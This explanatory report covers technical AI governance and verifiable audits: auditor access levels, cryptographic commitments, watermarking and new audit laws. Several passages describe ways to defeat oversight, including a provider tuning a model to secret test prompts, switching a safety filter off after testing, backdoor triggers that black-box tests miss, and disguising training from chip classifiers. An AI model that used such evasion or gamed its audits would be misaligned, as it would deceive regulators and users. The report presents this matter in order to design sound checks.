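# Technical AI governance and verifiable audits: what regulators can rely on

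## AI audits and the basic terms

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard or claim. Someone other than the system's builders carries it out. Several governments have written audits into their AI rules, and some companies invite outsiders to test a model before its release. Regulators, customers and others who rely on an audit usually cannot repeat it. The model is a trade secret and the test questions are often secret too, so the public has to take the audit report on trust.

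Technical AI governance (TAIG) is the research field that works on such problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. The paper lists verifiable audits among the field's open problems. A verifiable audit produces evidence that lets an outsider check what the auditor tested, how, and with what result. Readers need a few terms from machine learning and cryptography to follow the debate about these audits.

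### Models, benchmarks and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. Most of its behavior comes from training rather than from code that programmers write by hand. During training, software runs a vast number of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, to improve the outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

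Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model, copy it, or train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Many companies therefore keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model only over the internet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call such models closed-weight. Anybody can download an open-weight model.

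The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks some replies. In an audit, testing the model alone can give different results from testing the finished chatbot with its filter, so a rule has to specify which of them it covers.

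A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of a model or system, and running a benchmark is one way to do it. Evaluators also do red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make the system misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.

The same model can score differently on the same benchmark from one run to the next. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts per benchmark. On a benchmark for toxic language, a compressed copy of the model, with the weights rounded to save memory, produced toxic output in 2.4% of test cases. Two more runs of the compressed copy on other machine setups gave 2.0% and 1.7%, and the uncompressed model scored 2.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences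 between the three compressed runs to randomness in how a language model picks its words.

A second weakness is data contamination. If benchmark questions end up in the training data, the model's score rises even though the model has become no better at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. This is the main reason an auditor may want to keep test questions secret.

### What counts as an audit

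Bengio and colleagues count reviews that an organization carries out on itself as audits, but much of the writing on AI governance reserves the word for checks by outsiders. The narrower sense is the useful one for a regulator, who needs to know who did the checking.

Brundage and colleagues divide the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures the system or the company's practices, which the auditor can then compare with a standard the company never mentioned. An audit needs both because a company can easily pass verification by making a weak claim, such as that it "thought about safety" before a release.

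The provider's own staff carry out internal testing. They know the system best and can fix a fault before release. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as independent. Internal testing also involves a conflict of interest, because a safety team can come under pressure to sign off early when the company has set a launch date.

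Companies also write their own published documentation, usually a model card or system card that describes what a model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it poses. Brundage and colleagues object that such public information rarely includes the precise test conditions, and that readers cannot find out whether the company softened or withheld bad results. System cards and audits work well together because an auditor can check the card's claims, but a card on its own is evidence from an interested party.

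Certification is a formal decision that a product meets a set of requirements, often shown by a label. The nearest thing in AI law is the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, each such system will need this assessment, a signed declaration and a CE label before it goes on the market. Verma and colleagues explain that in certain cases a notified body, an independent organization that an EU member state has designated, carries out the assessment. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the label alone that an outsider examined the system. A certifier may base its decision on an audit, but the certificate records only that the system met the requirements, without the scope, evidence and reasoning that the audit report should contain.

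### Four parties and a 3% rule

Suppose a country allows a chat model on the market only if the model gives toxic replies to fewer than 3% of a defined set of 1,000 prompts. A fixed scoring program decides which replies count as toxic. The model passes with 29 toxic replies and fails with 30. The provider will not release the model's weights, and the auditor will not release its prompts.

The provider is the company that develops or offers the model and holds the weights. It knows far more than anyone else about the training data, the results of earlier tests, and which version of the model customers are using today. It wants to keep the weights secret because a rival could copy them and a criminal could remove the safeguards. It also prefers to keep its training methods from competitors.

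The auditor knows the prompts and the scoring program. If the provider obtained the prompts, it could train the model on those 1,000 cases and leave its behavior on everything else unchanged. The auditor also does not know whether the model it is testing is the one the provider sells.

The regulator decides whether the provider may sell the model. Regulators are one kind of decision-maker, a term that also covers legislators and other officials who must decide whether to require, accept or act on an audit. Schnabl and colleagues assume that the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and test data in advance, and that the auditor shows them to nobody else. The regulator must therefore keep the code and data secret, and it knows hardly anything about the model.

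The user is the person or business that talks to the chatbot. Users know the least about the model, and their prompts may contain confidential information, such as a medical history or a draft contract. They want assurance that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit.

All of these demands for secrecy are reasonable, and some of them help the audit work. If the prompts for a 3% rule were public, the test would soon measure little more than how well providers had prepared for them.

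### How much the auditor can see

What an auditor can check depends on their access to the system, and the standard labels for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs to the system and study the outputs. This seems enough to check the 3% rule, because the auditor can send 1,000 prompts and count the toxic replies.

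According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Also according to the paper, black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a case like the 3% rule, because it is true only if the auditor's queries reach the same model that customers use, which is hard to confirm from the replies alone. The queries also go to the provider's servers, so the provider can read the prompts that the auditor meant to keep secret.

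Casper and colleagues add objections that apply even when the provider is honest. A chat model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. Black-box tests don't reliably find failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. The auditor also can't test the parts of the system separately. A chatbot might pass the 3% test because the model rarely produces toxic replies, or because a filter catches them.

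Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives auditors the whole model. They can inspect its weights and the intermediate values it computes while producing a reply, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that earlier safety training had only suppressed.

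Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists logs of computing use, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. In the invented case, training records could show whether the company had trained the model on toxic-language prompts much like the auditor's, and an engineer might mention that the team had spent a month tuning the model for the test.

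Papers define white-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) include the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. An official who reads that an audit was "white-box" therefore has reason to ask for a list of what the auditor saw. According to *AI Forensics*, after something has gone wrong, the model's owner typically has white-box access, while a company that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, meaning usage logs and settings but not the weights. The outside regulator, which has the public duty to judge the system, typically starts with black-box access, the least of the three.

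Outside auditors' access to leading AI models has improved slowly. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues found that voluntary outside audits of these models had, as far as was publicly known, involved black-box access and limited documentation. In 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some evaluators had been given more time and could see the model's written reasoning steps. But outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

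Providers have good reason to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from next-word probabilities, and that one who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, partly through interfaces that let an auditor run deep tests without being able to copy the weights. The auditor would still depend on the provider's software to run the tests faithfully. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), grades of confidence that rise as the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

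### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Even when an auditor has full access, everyone else must decide whether to believe the auditor's report. Three cryptographic tools can reduce how much they have to take on trust.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same method reduces a 16-gigabyte file of weights to 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore record exactly which model it tested without publishing the model.

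A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If an auditor signs a report with a toxicity rate of 3.4% and the provider changes the figure to 2.4%, the check fails. California's bill AB 1405, in the June 2026 version that CalMatters published, would require registered AI auditors to supply a signed and dated statement that they had followed the law's provisions. A signature, whether digital or on paper, shows that the auditor made the statement but doesn't show that the statement is true.

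A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it, so that the owner cannot swap the file later. It works like a note sealed in an envelope and left on the table before a bet. A simple way to make one is to add a long random string to the file and publish the hash of the two together. The random string matters when the content is easy to guess, because without it anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches.

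In the 3% case, the provider could commit to its weights and the auditor to its prompts before the test, and the auditor could sign the result. Neither side could then substitute another file unnoticed. But the regulator would still have no evidence that the test had used the committed files, and someone would still have to run the secret weights on the secret prompts without revealing either. Researchers have proposed two main ways to show that the test used the committed files. One is to run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The other is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else.

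## What technical AI governance is

Technical AI governance adapts existing tools, such as hashes and digital signatures, and develops new ones for people who have to make decisions about AI. Reuel and colleagues set out the field in a 2024 paper, revised in April 2025, for technical researchers and research funders. They call the paper's catalog of open problems incomplete.

"Technical" in their definition covers both analysis, such as measurements, experiments and forecasts, and tools, which range from test software to modified chips. "Governance" includes company policies and other government decisions as well as law. Feng and Pang (2025) mention Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for its own models, alongside the AI laws of the EU and South Korea. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk based on the paper, Bucknall (2025) points out that officials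 also need sound technical information when they buy AI systems or decide not to regulate them.

### Three functions

Reuel and colleagues give the field three functions, one of which is to identify where someone needs to intervene. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that such thresholds miss models that become more capable after training by computing for longer on each answer. In a hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when the model makes many attempts or reasons at length. A regulator who looked only at training would miss the second model because it falls below the EU's threshold.

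Technical AI governance also informs decisions by estimating how well a proposed measure would work. Some governments may want to control AI training by monitoring large clusters of chips. Robi Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated what would happen if a developer spread the training over many small clusters linked by the internet. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, the developer could pass 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small for regulators to track. The cost would be unappealing but not prohibitive. Rahman concludes that a threshold would need support from chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered hardware.

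The remaining function is to improve the options for enforcement, incentives and compliance, which usually means building something. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that detects when a chip is training an AI model from signs such as memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody had systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari also describe how to build classifiers for disguised training. An inspector would want these classifiers tested hardest, since an honest company has no reason to disguise its training.

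### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues sort the field's open problems by six capacities, the abilities a decision-maker needs. Assessment is the ability to evaluate a system's technical properties, risks and wider effects on society. Access is the ability to interact with a system and obtain data about it without unreasonably invading anyone's privacy. Verification is the ability to check claims about how a system was developed, what it can do or how safe it is. Security is the ability to protect the parts of a system from theft, misuse and tampering.

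The other two capacities are broader. Operationalization turns aims into workable procedures and requirements. In the invented case from the previous section, this meant turning "chatbots should not be abusive" into "fewer than 3% toxic replies on 1,000 prompts". Ecosystem monitoring tracks changes in how AI is developed and used, and in its effects. The regulator could learn from it, for instance, that most people had moved to a kind of chatbot that the 3% rule did not cover.

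Operationalizing a policy takes more than one attempt. Bucknall describes technical experts who propose different ways of counting the computing power that goes into a model, each of which brings a different number of models under the rule. Policymakers may then realize that they wanted to cover only a handful and ask the experts to raise the threshold. The experts cannot set the threshold alone because it depends on the policy's purpose.

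The capacities can also fail separately. Bucknall showed figures from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers rate how much AI developers disclose. Developers averaged 89% for reporting what their models could do and 15% for reporting their models' impacts. Secrecy may explain some of the low score, but Bucknall suggests that developers may have little to report because nobody has a good way to measure impacts. If so, requiring developers to disclose them would achieve little until assessment improved.

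Reuel and colleagues pair each of the first four capacities with four targets: data, computing power ("compute"), models and algorithms, and deployment. For each combination, the table gives one of their open problems in plain words.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic material in training data | Tell AI training from other work on a chip | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on people and society |
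| Access | Let outsiders study a data set without exposing private information | Reduce inequality in access to computing power | Let outsiders examine a model | Let outsiders study records of use |
| Verification | Check which data trained a model | Check where a chip is | Check a model's claimed properties | Carry out verifiable audits |
| Security | Stop people from extracting training data | Make chips resistant to tampering | Prevent theft of a model | Detect attacks on a system in use |

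Verifiable audits fall under verification and deployment in the table, but an audit of the 3% rule would depend on work from across the table. The prompts have to measure toxicity reliably, which is a problem of assessment. If they don't, even a perfect proof that the auditor used them is worth very little. The test also has to run on the provider's model while keeping the weights secret.

### Neighboring fields

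Technical AI governance helps regulators and others judge and direct the companies that build AI systems. It differs from AI safety research, which tries to make the systems behave well and to understand why they sometimes don't. For example, developing a training method that makes a chatbot less abusive is safety research, but developing a test that lets a regulator compare the chatbot with a legal limit is governance work. The two fields share many methods, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in their discussion of security.

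Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Feng and Pang's workshop at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction was about sociotechnical AI governance. They credit technical AI governance with highlighting the need for technical research and expertise, and present the sociotechnical approach alongside it. Under the 3% rule, a sociotechnical researcher might ask who chose the definition of "toxic", or whether the scoring program wrongly labels a minority dialect as abuse. Cryptography can lock the scoring program before the test, but it can't establish whether the program is fair.

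Finance has related tools under other names. Banks use regulatory technology (RegTech) to comply with rules, for example by screening payments for signs of money laundering. The authorities that oversee banks use supervisory technology (SupTech). Reuel and colleagues mention this work in a footnote. A financial supervisor may use AI to look for fraud, but it is still overseeing a bank, whereas technical AI governance is concerned with overseeing the AI system or its developer.

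AI governance has borrowed at least one idea directly from finance. Banks must establish who their customers are, and Ansari's hardware paper describes proposals to put a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. One company can carry out this duty easily enough, but a customer it refuses can split the work among several others. *Beyond Training* adds that identity checks work better for a large customer renting thousands of chips for months than for many small, automated requests to a finished model.

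### A safety filter and other hard cases

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that blocks toxic replies. The filter is a safety measure because it changes what users see. A method for proving to a regulator that the filter is switched on is technical AI governance, and Reuel and colleagues discuss that kind of check together with verifiable audits. The distinction matters because a provider could run an excellent filter during the test and switch it off afterward to save money, and improving the filter would not help the regulator notice.

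Engineers can use a benchmark to find and fix faults, which is safety work, and a regulator can use the same questions to enforce a limit, which is governance.

Models that resist modification are harder to classify. Reuel and colleagues include them in their catalog, although making such a model means changing how it works. Including them makes sense because a rule about the safeguards on open-weight models would be hard to enforce if anyone could download a model and remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 16 open problems that include training algorithms as well as evaluations and ecosystem monitoring.

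Other researchers use the label more loosely. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei's proposal for a 2026 conference workshop, lists safeguards as part of the field. The call for papers in AIGOV's *The 3rd International AI Governance Workshop* puts alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems pursue what people intend, under technical AI governance. On that reading most AI safety research would qualify, and the label would be of little use to a research funder. A more useful test is whether the work lets a regulator, customer or other outsider check or enforce something they couldn't before. A better filter, for example, does not meet that test on its own.

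### Techno-solutionism and dual use

Reuel and colleagues argue that technical work is only one part of AI governance and should support political and sociotechnical solutions. They make this point because a field that builds tools for government is open to the charge of techno-solutionism, the belief that a social or political problem has a technical fix. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly argues that technical tools can support legal and ethical governance but cannot replace it.

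That reply is fair as a statement of intent, but it doesn't help an official judge when a problem has stopped being technical. According to *Deciding how to respond* (2025), which argues for more deliberation in AI policy, technical approaches to policymaking reach their limits when a problem is ambiguous or contested, or when the effects of a policy are hard to determine in the short to medium term. The 3% rule is contested because people disagree about which replies are toxic and how many a society should tolerate. The law can also prohibit a tool that works. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, a mechanism that is "technically excellent but legally impermissible" is not viable.

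Sometimes the main obstacle is organizational. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed a startup where one AI governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. The rules existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. The officer made progress by adding a workshop to a strategy meeting that was already bringing the remote developers to headquarters. The study concludes that the difficulty of building governance into a company with few resources is "not primarily technical". Findings from one startup may not apply to large AI companies, but they are a useful warning that a new tool may go unused.

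Research in technical AI governance sometimes favors non-technical measures. Aaron Scher of MIRI examined more than 20 ways for countries to verify restrictions on AI research, from reviews of training code to international search warrants. Whistleblower protection stood out as easy to introduce, and it requires no technical research.

Researchers may also concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) applied the six capacities to AI systems that governments use in diplomacy, sanctions and military decisions. They screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for such work. Those papers dealt overwhelmingly with assessment and much less with access, verification or security. This screening can miss papers, but it would have to miss a great many to change these findings.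 Pozniak and Sania also point out that defining success in foreign policy is partly political, since a government may want security, trade and re-election at once. They still want more technical research, on smaller tasks that people can evaluate, with humans combining the results.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which deals with civilians who use AI in cyber operations during a war, criticizes the field's existing tools by name. A lawyer judging such a case may need to know what the person specified when setting up the system and what the system generated afterward. Current tools measure how capable a model is, where a piece of content came from, or who used how much computing power, but none records which choices were the human's and which were the machine's. The paper proposes another technical instrument to fill this gap.

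A separate objection is dual use, since a tool that lets a regulator see how people use computing power could also help a government spy on them. Reuel and colleagues concede the risk and return to it when discussing how to verify what a chip is computing. Some newer designs try to limit what inspectors learn. In a proposal by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, a device copies everything that enters or leaves a data center and sends hashes of it offsite. Auditors never receive the data, but they can ask the owner to send the same inputs again and can then check that the hashes match.

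Such designs protect the contents, but they don't remove the danger. Ansari warns in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests to a model directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Ansari's hardware paper also describes proposals for chips that would perform only as much computation as a license allowed. A government that issued the licenses could refuse one to a political opponent, and encryption would not prevent this. An audit of the 3% rule carries less privacy risk because it uses the auditor's prompts rather than real users' conversations, but using the same method to check a live service could carry more.

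### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have quickly taken an interest in the agenda. Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) held the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* in July 2025, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver. The European think tank interface, which was involved in the event, said it was needed because both regulators and AI companies often lack the tools to put policies into effect. The workshop returned in 2026, in Seoul, although Soder and Wei said in their proposal that the field still had no consistent venue of its own.

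MIRI, which favors an international agreement to restrict AI training, contributed six papers to the second workshop, all related to restricting AI or checking how people use AI chips. Cankaya won the best paper award for a method of checking inference, the running of a finished model. The inspector runs recorded inputs through the same software on another machine and compares the outputs. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic had seemed to rule out an exact match, and accepting an approximate match could let somebody hide information in the discrepancies. Cankaya found that most of the variation comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. If the inspector knows the arrangement, the outputs match exactly, even on different hardware.

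Policymakers have also taken part. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a two-day conference in Washington in March 2026 that brought together more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI development without unrestricted access to model weights. Attendance shows interest in the field but doesn't give regulators a way to enforce rules.

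Ansari's two papers are closer to what an official could use, since they sort proposals by function and by how close each is to working. The hardware paper, from April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. They range from billing records cloud companies already keep to counters inside the chip that would measure every computation. *Beyond Training*, from September, does the same for 20 mechanisms that apply when people run a finished model. It also covers who might cheat, because a developer, a company that deploys the model, a user and someone who retrains it can each defeat different controls. Ansari complains in both papers that policy writers and engineers have worked too far apart, so treaty proposals rely on devices nobody has built. In the hardware paper, the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

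## The gap between what policy requires and what can be checked

Some domestic AI laws, like the treaty proposals that Ansari criticizes, require things that nobody knows how to do or check. The policy-implementation gap is the difference between what AI rules require and what people can do and check with existing tools and knowledge. It includes two problems that need different remedies. Sometimes the tool a rule depends on does not exist or does not work, and sometimes officials lack the information to tell whether a tool works.

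The 3% rule for toxic replies could run into either problem. If no scoring program can recognize toxic replies reliably, the regulator has to wait for researchers to build a better one. But suppose a company sells a scoring program advertised as 99% accurate. A model that gives 25 toxic replies to 1,000 prompts should pass. If the program catches all 25 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 975 harmless replies, it will count about 35 and the model will fail. If the program instead makes 10 mistakes, all of them missed toxic replies, a model that gives 38 toxic replies could pass with a count of 28.

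The regulator therefore needs to know which mistakes the program makes and on what kinds of speech the company tested it. An independent test of the program would help, and so would a staff member who knew what to ask, but more research on toxicity would do little. Without such a test and such a person, the regulator may reject a good tool or accept a bad one, and if it accepts a bad one, it will believe it has no gap to close.

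### The 2024 position paper

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared what governments were asking for with what researchers could do at the time. It covers five policy documents: the EU's AI Act, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), President Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023), and two sets of Chinese rules, one on recommendation algorithms and the other on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes. It groups the technical requirements in these documents under data, computing power, models and output, and compares them with published research. Reuel and Bucknall, who both worked on *Position*, went on to lead *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

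The AI Act asks developers of high-risk systems to pay attention to possible biases in their data sets. Reuel and colleagues point out that this first requires a definition of fairness, and that none is universally accepted. The American and Chinese documents call for the protection of personal information, but attackers could get language models to reveal it from their training data, and no robust defense was available. The Blueprint also promised people control over how companies use their data. But outsiders could rarely find out what a model had been trained on, and even people who knew their data had been used could not tell how it had affected the model's behavior.

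The requirement on computing power is easier to meet. A provider whose training run passes the AI Act's computing threshold must notify the European Commission, and an honest provider can do so. Catching a provider that stays silent is harder, because as of 2024 there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model. The chip classifiers described in the previous section are an attempt to provide one.

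For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The position paper cites a review which found that no evaluations existed for many risks. Researchers disagreed about how far to trust the evaluations that did exist. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, still calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and how those risks might arise.

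The Chinese rules require content recommendation companies to promote "mainstream values" and stop negative information from spreading. But methods for steering a model toward chosen values worked only some of the time, and users could get around them.

These examples show that the problem occurred in all three jurisdictions, but not how common it was. The paper uses selected passages to illustrate a point and does not count how many requirements in a document already had adequate tools. Some of the mismatches have little to do with missing technology. The Blueprint's principle that people "should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems" is an aim, and no tool could satisfy it until somebody had decided what counted as unsafe. Similarly, researchers can measure a dozen kinds of bias, but a legislature or a court has to choose which of them the law forbids.

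### Watermarking

A watermark for AI-generated content is a signal that software can detect but people normally can't. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The executive order that followed in October sought standards for authenticating content and for labeling and detecting synthetic content. The technology was much better at some of these tasks than at others.

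One common method of watermarking text adjusts the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word. The provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, then slightly raises the probabilities of the words in one half. The reader doesn't notice the change, but a detector that has the key can repeat the split at every word and count how many words came from the favored half.

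In a passage of 200 words by a human author, about 100 should fall in the favored half, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½). A count of 140 would turn up by chance in fewer than one in 100 million such passages, so a count that high is strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote the text. Suppose someone then rewrites the passage and the count drops to 110. Human writing reaches 110 about one time in eleven, so a detector that flagged every such passage would wrongly flag the work of many human authors.

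Watermarking also depends on the provider's cooperation. Someone who wants to pass off AI text as human can use a model without a watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking code. The executive order called for both watermarking and the detection of AI content that has no watermark. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues reported significant advances in watermarking but found that detection without a watermark was difficult in every medium.

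The technique has improved since then. In October 2024, Google DeepMind reported a trial covering nearly 20 million replies from its Gemini chatbot, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked replies about equally. Companies might agree to use a watermark that doesn't make their product worse. But the trial didn't address text from other companies' models, and heavy rewriting still weakens the signal.

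President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act requires some providers to offer users a visible label for images, video and audio, according to a legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California aligned the timing of its watermark rules with the EU's in August 2026.

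When a rule applies only as far as is feasible, a missing tool lowers the requirement to whatever works. Someone then has to decide what is feasible, and the provider knows most about that, so the lack of information becomes more serious. If a provider tells a regulator that its watermark survives editing, the regulator needs to know how often the detector misses paraphrased or translated text and how often it wrongly flags human writing. Those figures should come from texts that the provider did not choose. But the provider may refuse to hand over the detector, with some justification, because someone who had it could keep editing a passage until the watermark disappeared.

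### What the audit laws require

Several governments now provide for outsiders to check AI companies, rather than relying on disclosure alone. The table shows the main rules as of the end of 2026.

| Rule | Who checks | What they can see | Method for proving the result to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The model, through an online interface or other technical means, including source code | None |
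| Illinois SB 315 | A third party that the developer hires every year | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None beyond the lead auditor's signature |
| California SB 813 | State-designated auditors, if a company chooses to hire one | No right of access | None, though auditors must propose methods |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | No right of access, but the report must state gaps in access | None beyond the auditor's signed statement |
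| New York RAISE Act | No auditor required | No right of access | None |

The Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to check whether the provider complies with the AI Act when documents don't settle the matter. It can fine a provider that refuses access. The Act leaves the details to later rules and doesn't specify how the Commission should confirm that the model it tests through an interface is the one customers use. This may be manageable for an official with a right to inspect source code, but a customer or a foreign regulator would still have to trust the Commission's result.

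Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers, and the third, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

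The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's central section, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so toxic replies would not qualify. The developer also writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A company that sets lenient thresholds and keeps to them could therefore receive a clean report. Brundage and colleagues see this weakness in verifying claims without evaluating the system.

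The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but auditors have much less to follow when assessing the safety of frontier models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes a voluntary federal framework from 2023 as the only generally recognized one for managing AI risk.

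The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for documents that thieves or rivals would want, but they may leave the auditor with no evidence that a second auditor could examine. The final report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then publishes a redacted copy. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the copy sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is also redacted. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

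*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, presents the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is fair if verification means review by a qualified outsider, but not in the sense that matters for a verifiable audit, because the law leaves the public roughly where it was, with a signed report and no way to check it. One clause requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format would let software compare different companies' summaries, but it would not show whether the figures in them are true.

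California has started by focusing on AI auditors in two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

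SB 813 comes closer than the Illinois law to addressing audit methods, because an applicant must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. An auditor could propose to run its tests in protected hardware or to publish a cryptographic proof. The agency would then have to judge whether the technique worked, probably with few precedents and less expertise than the applicant. It can consult academics and other auditors, and the law directs it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

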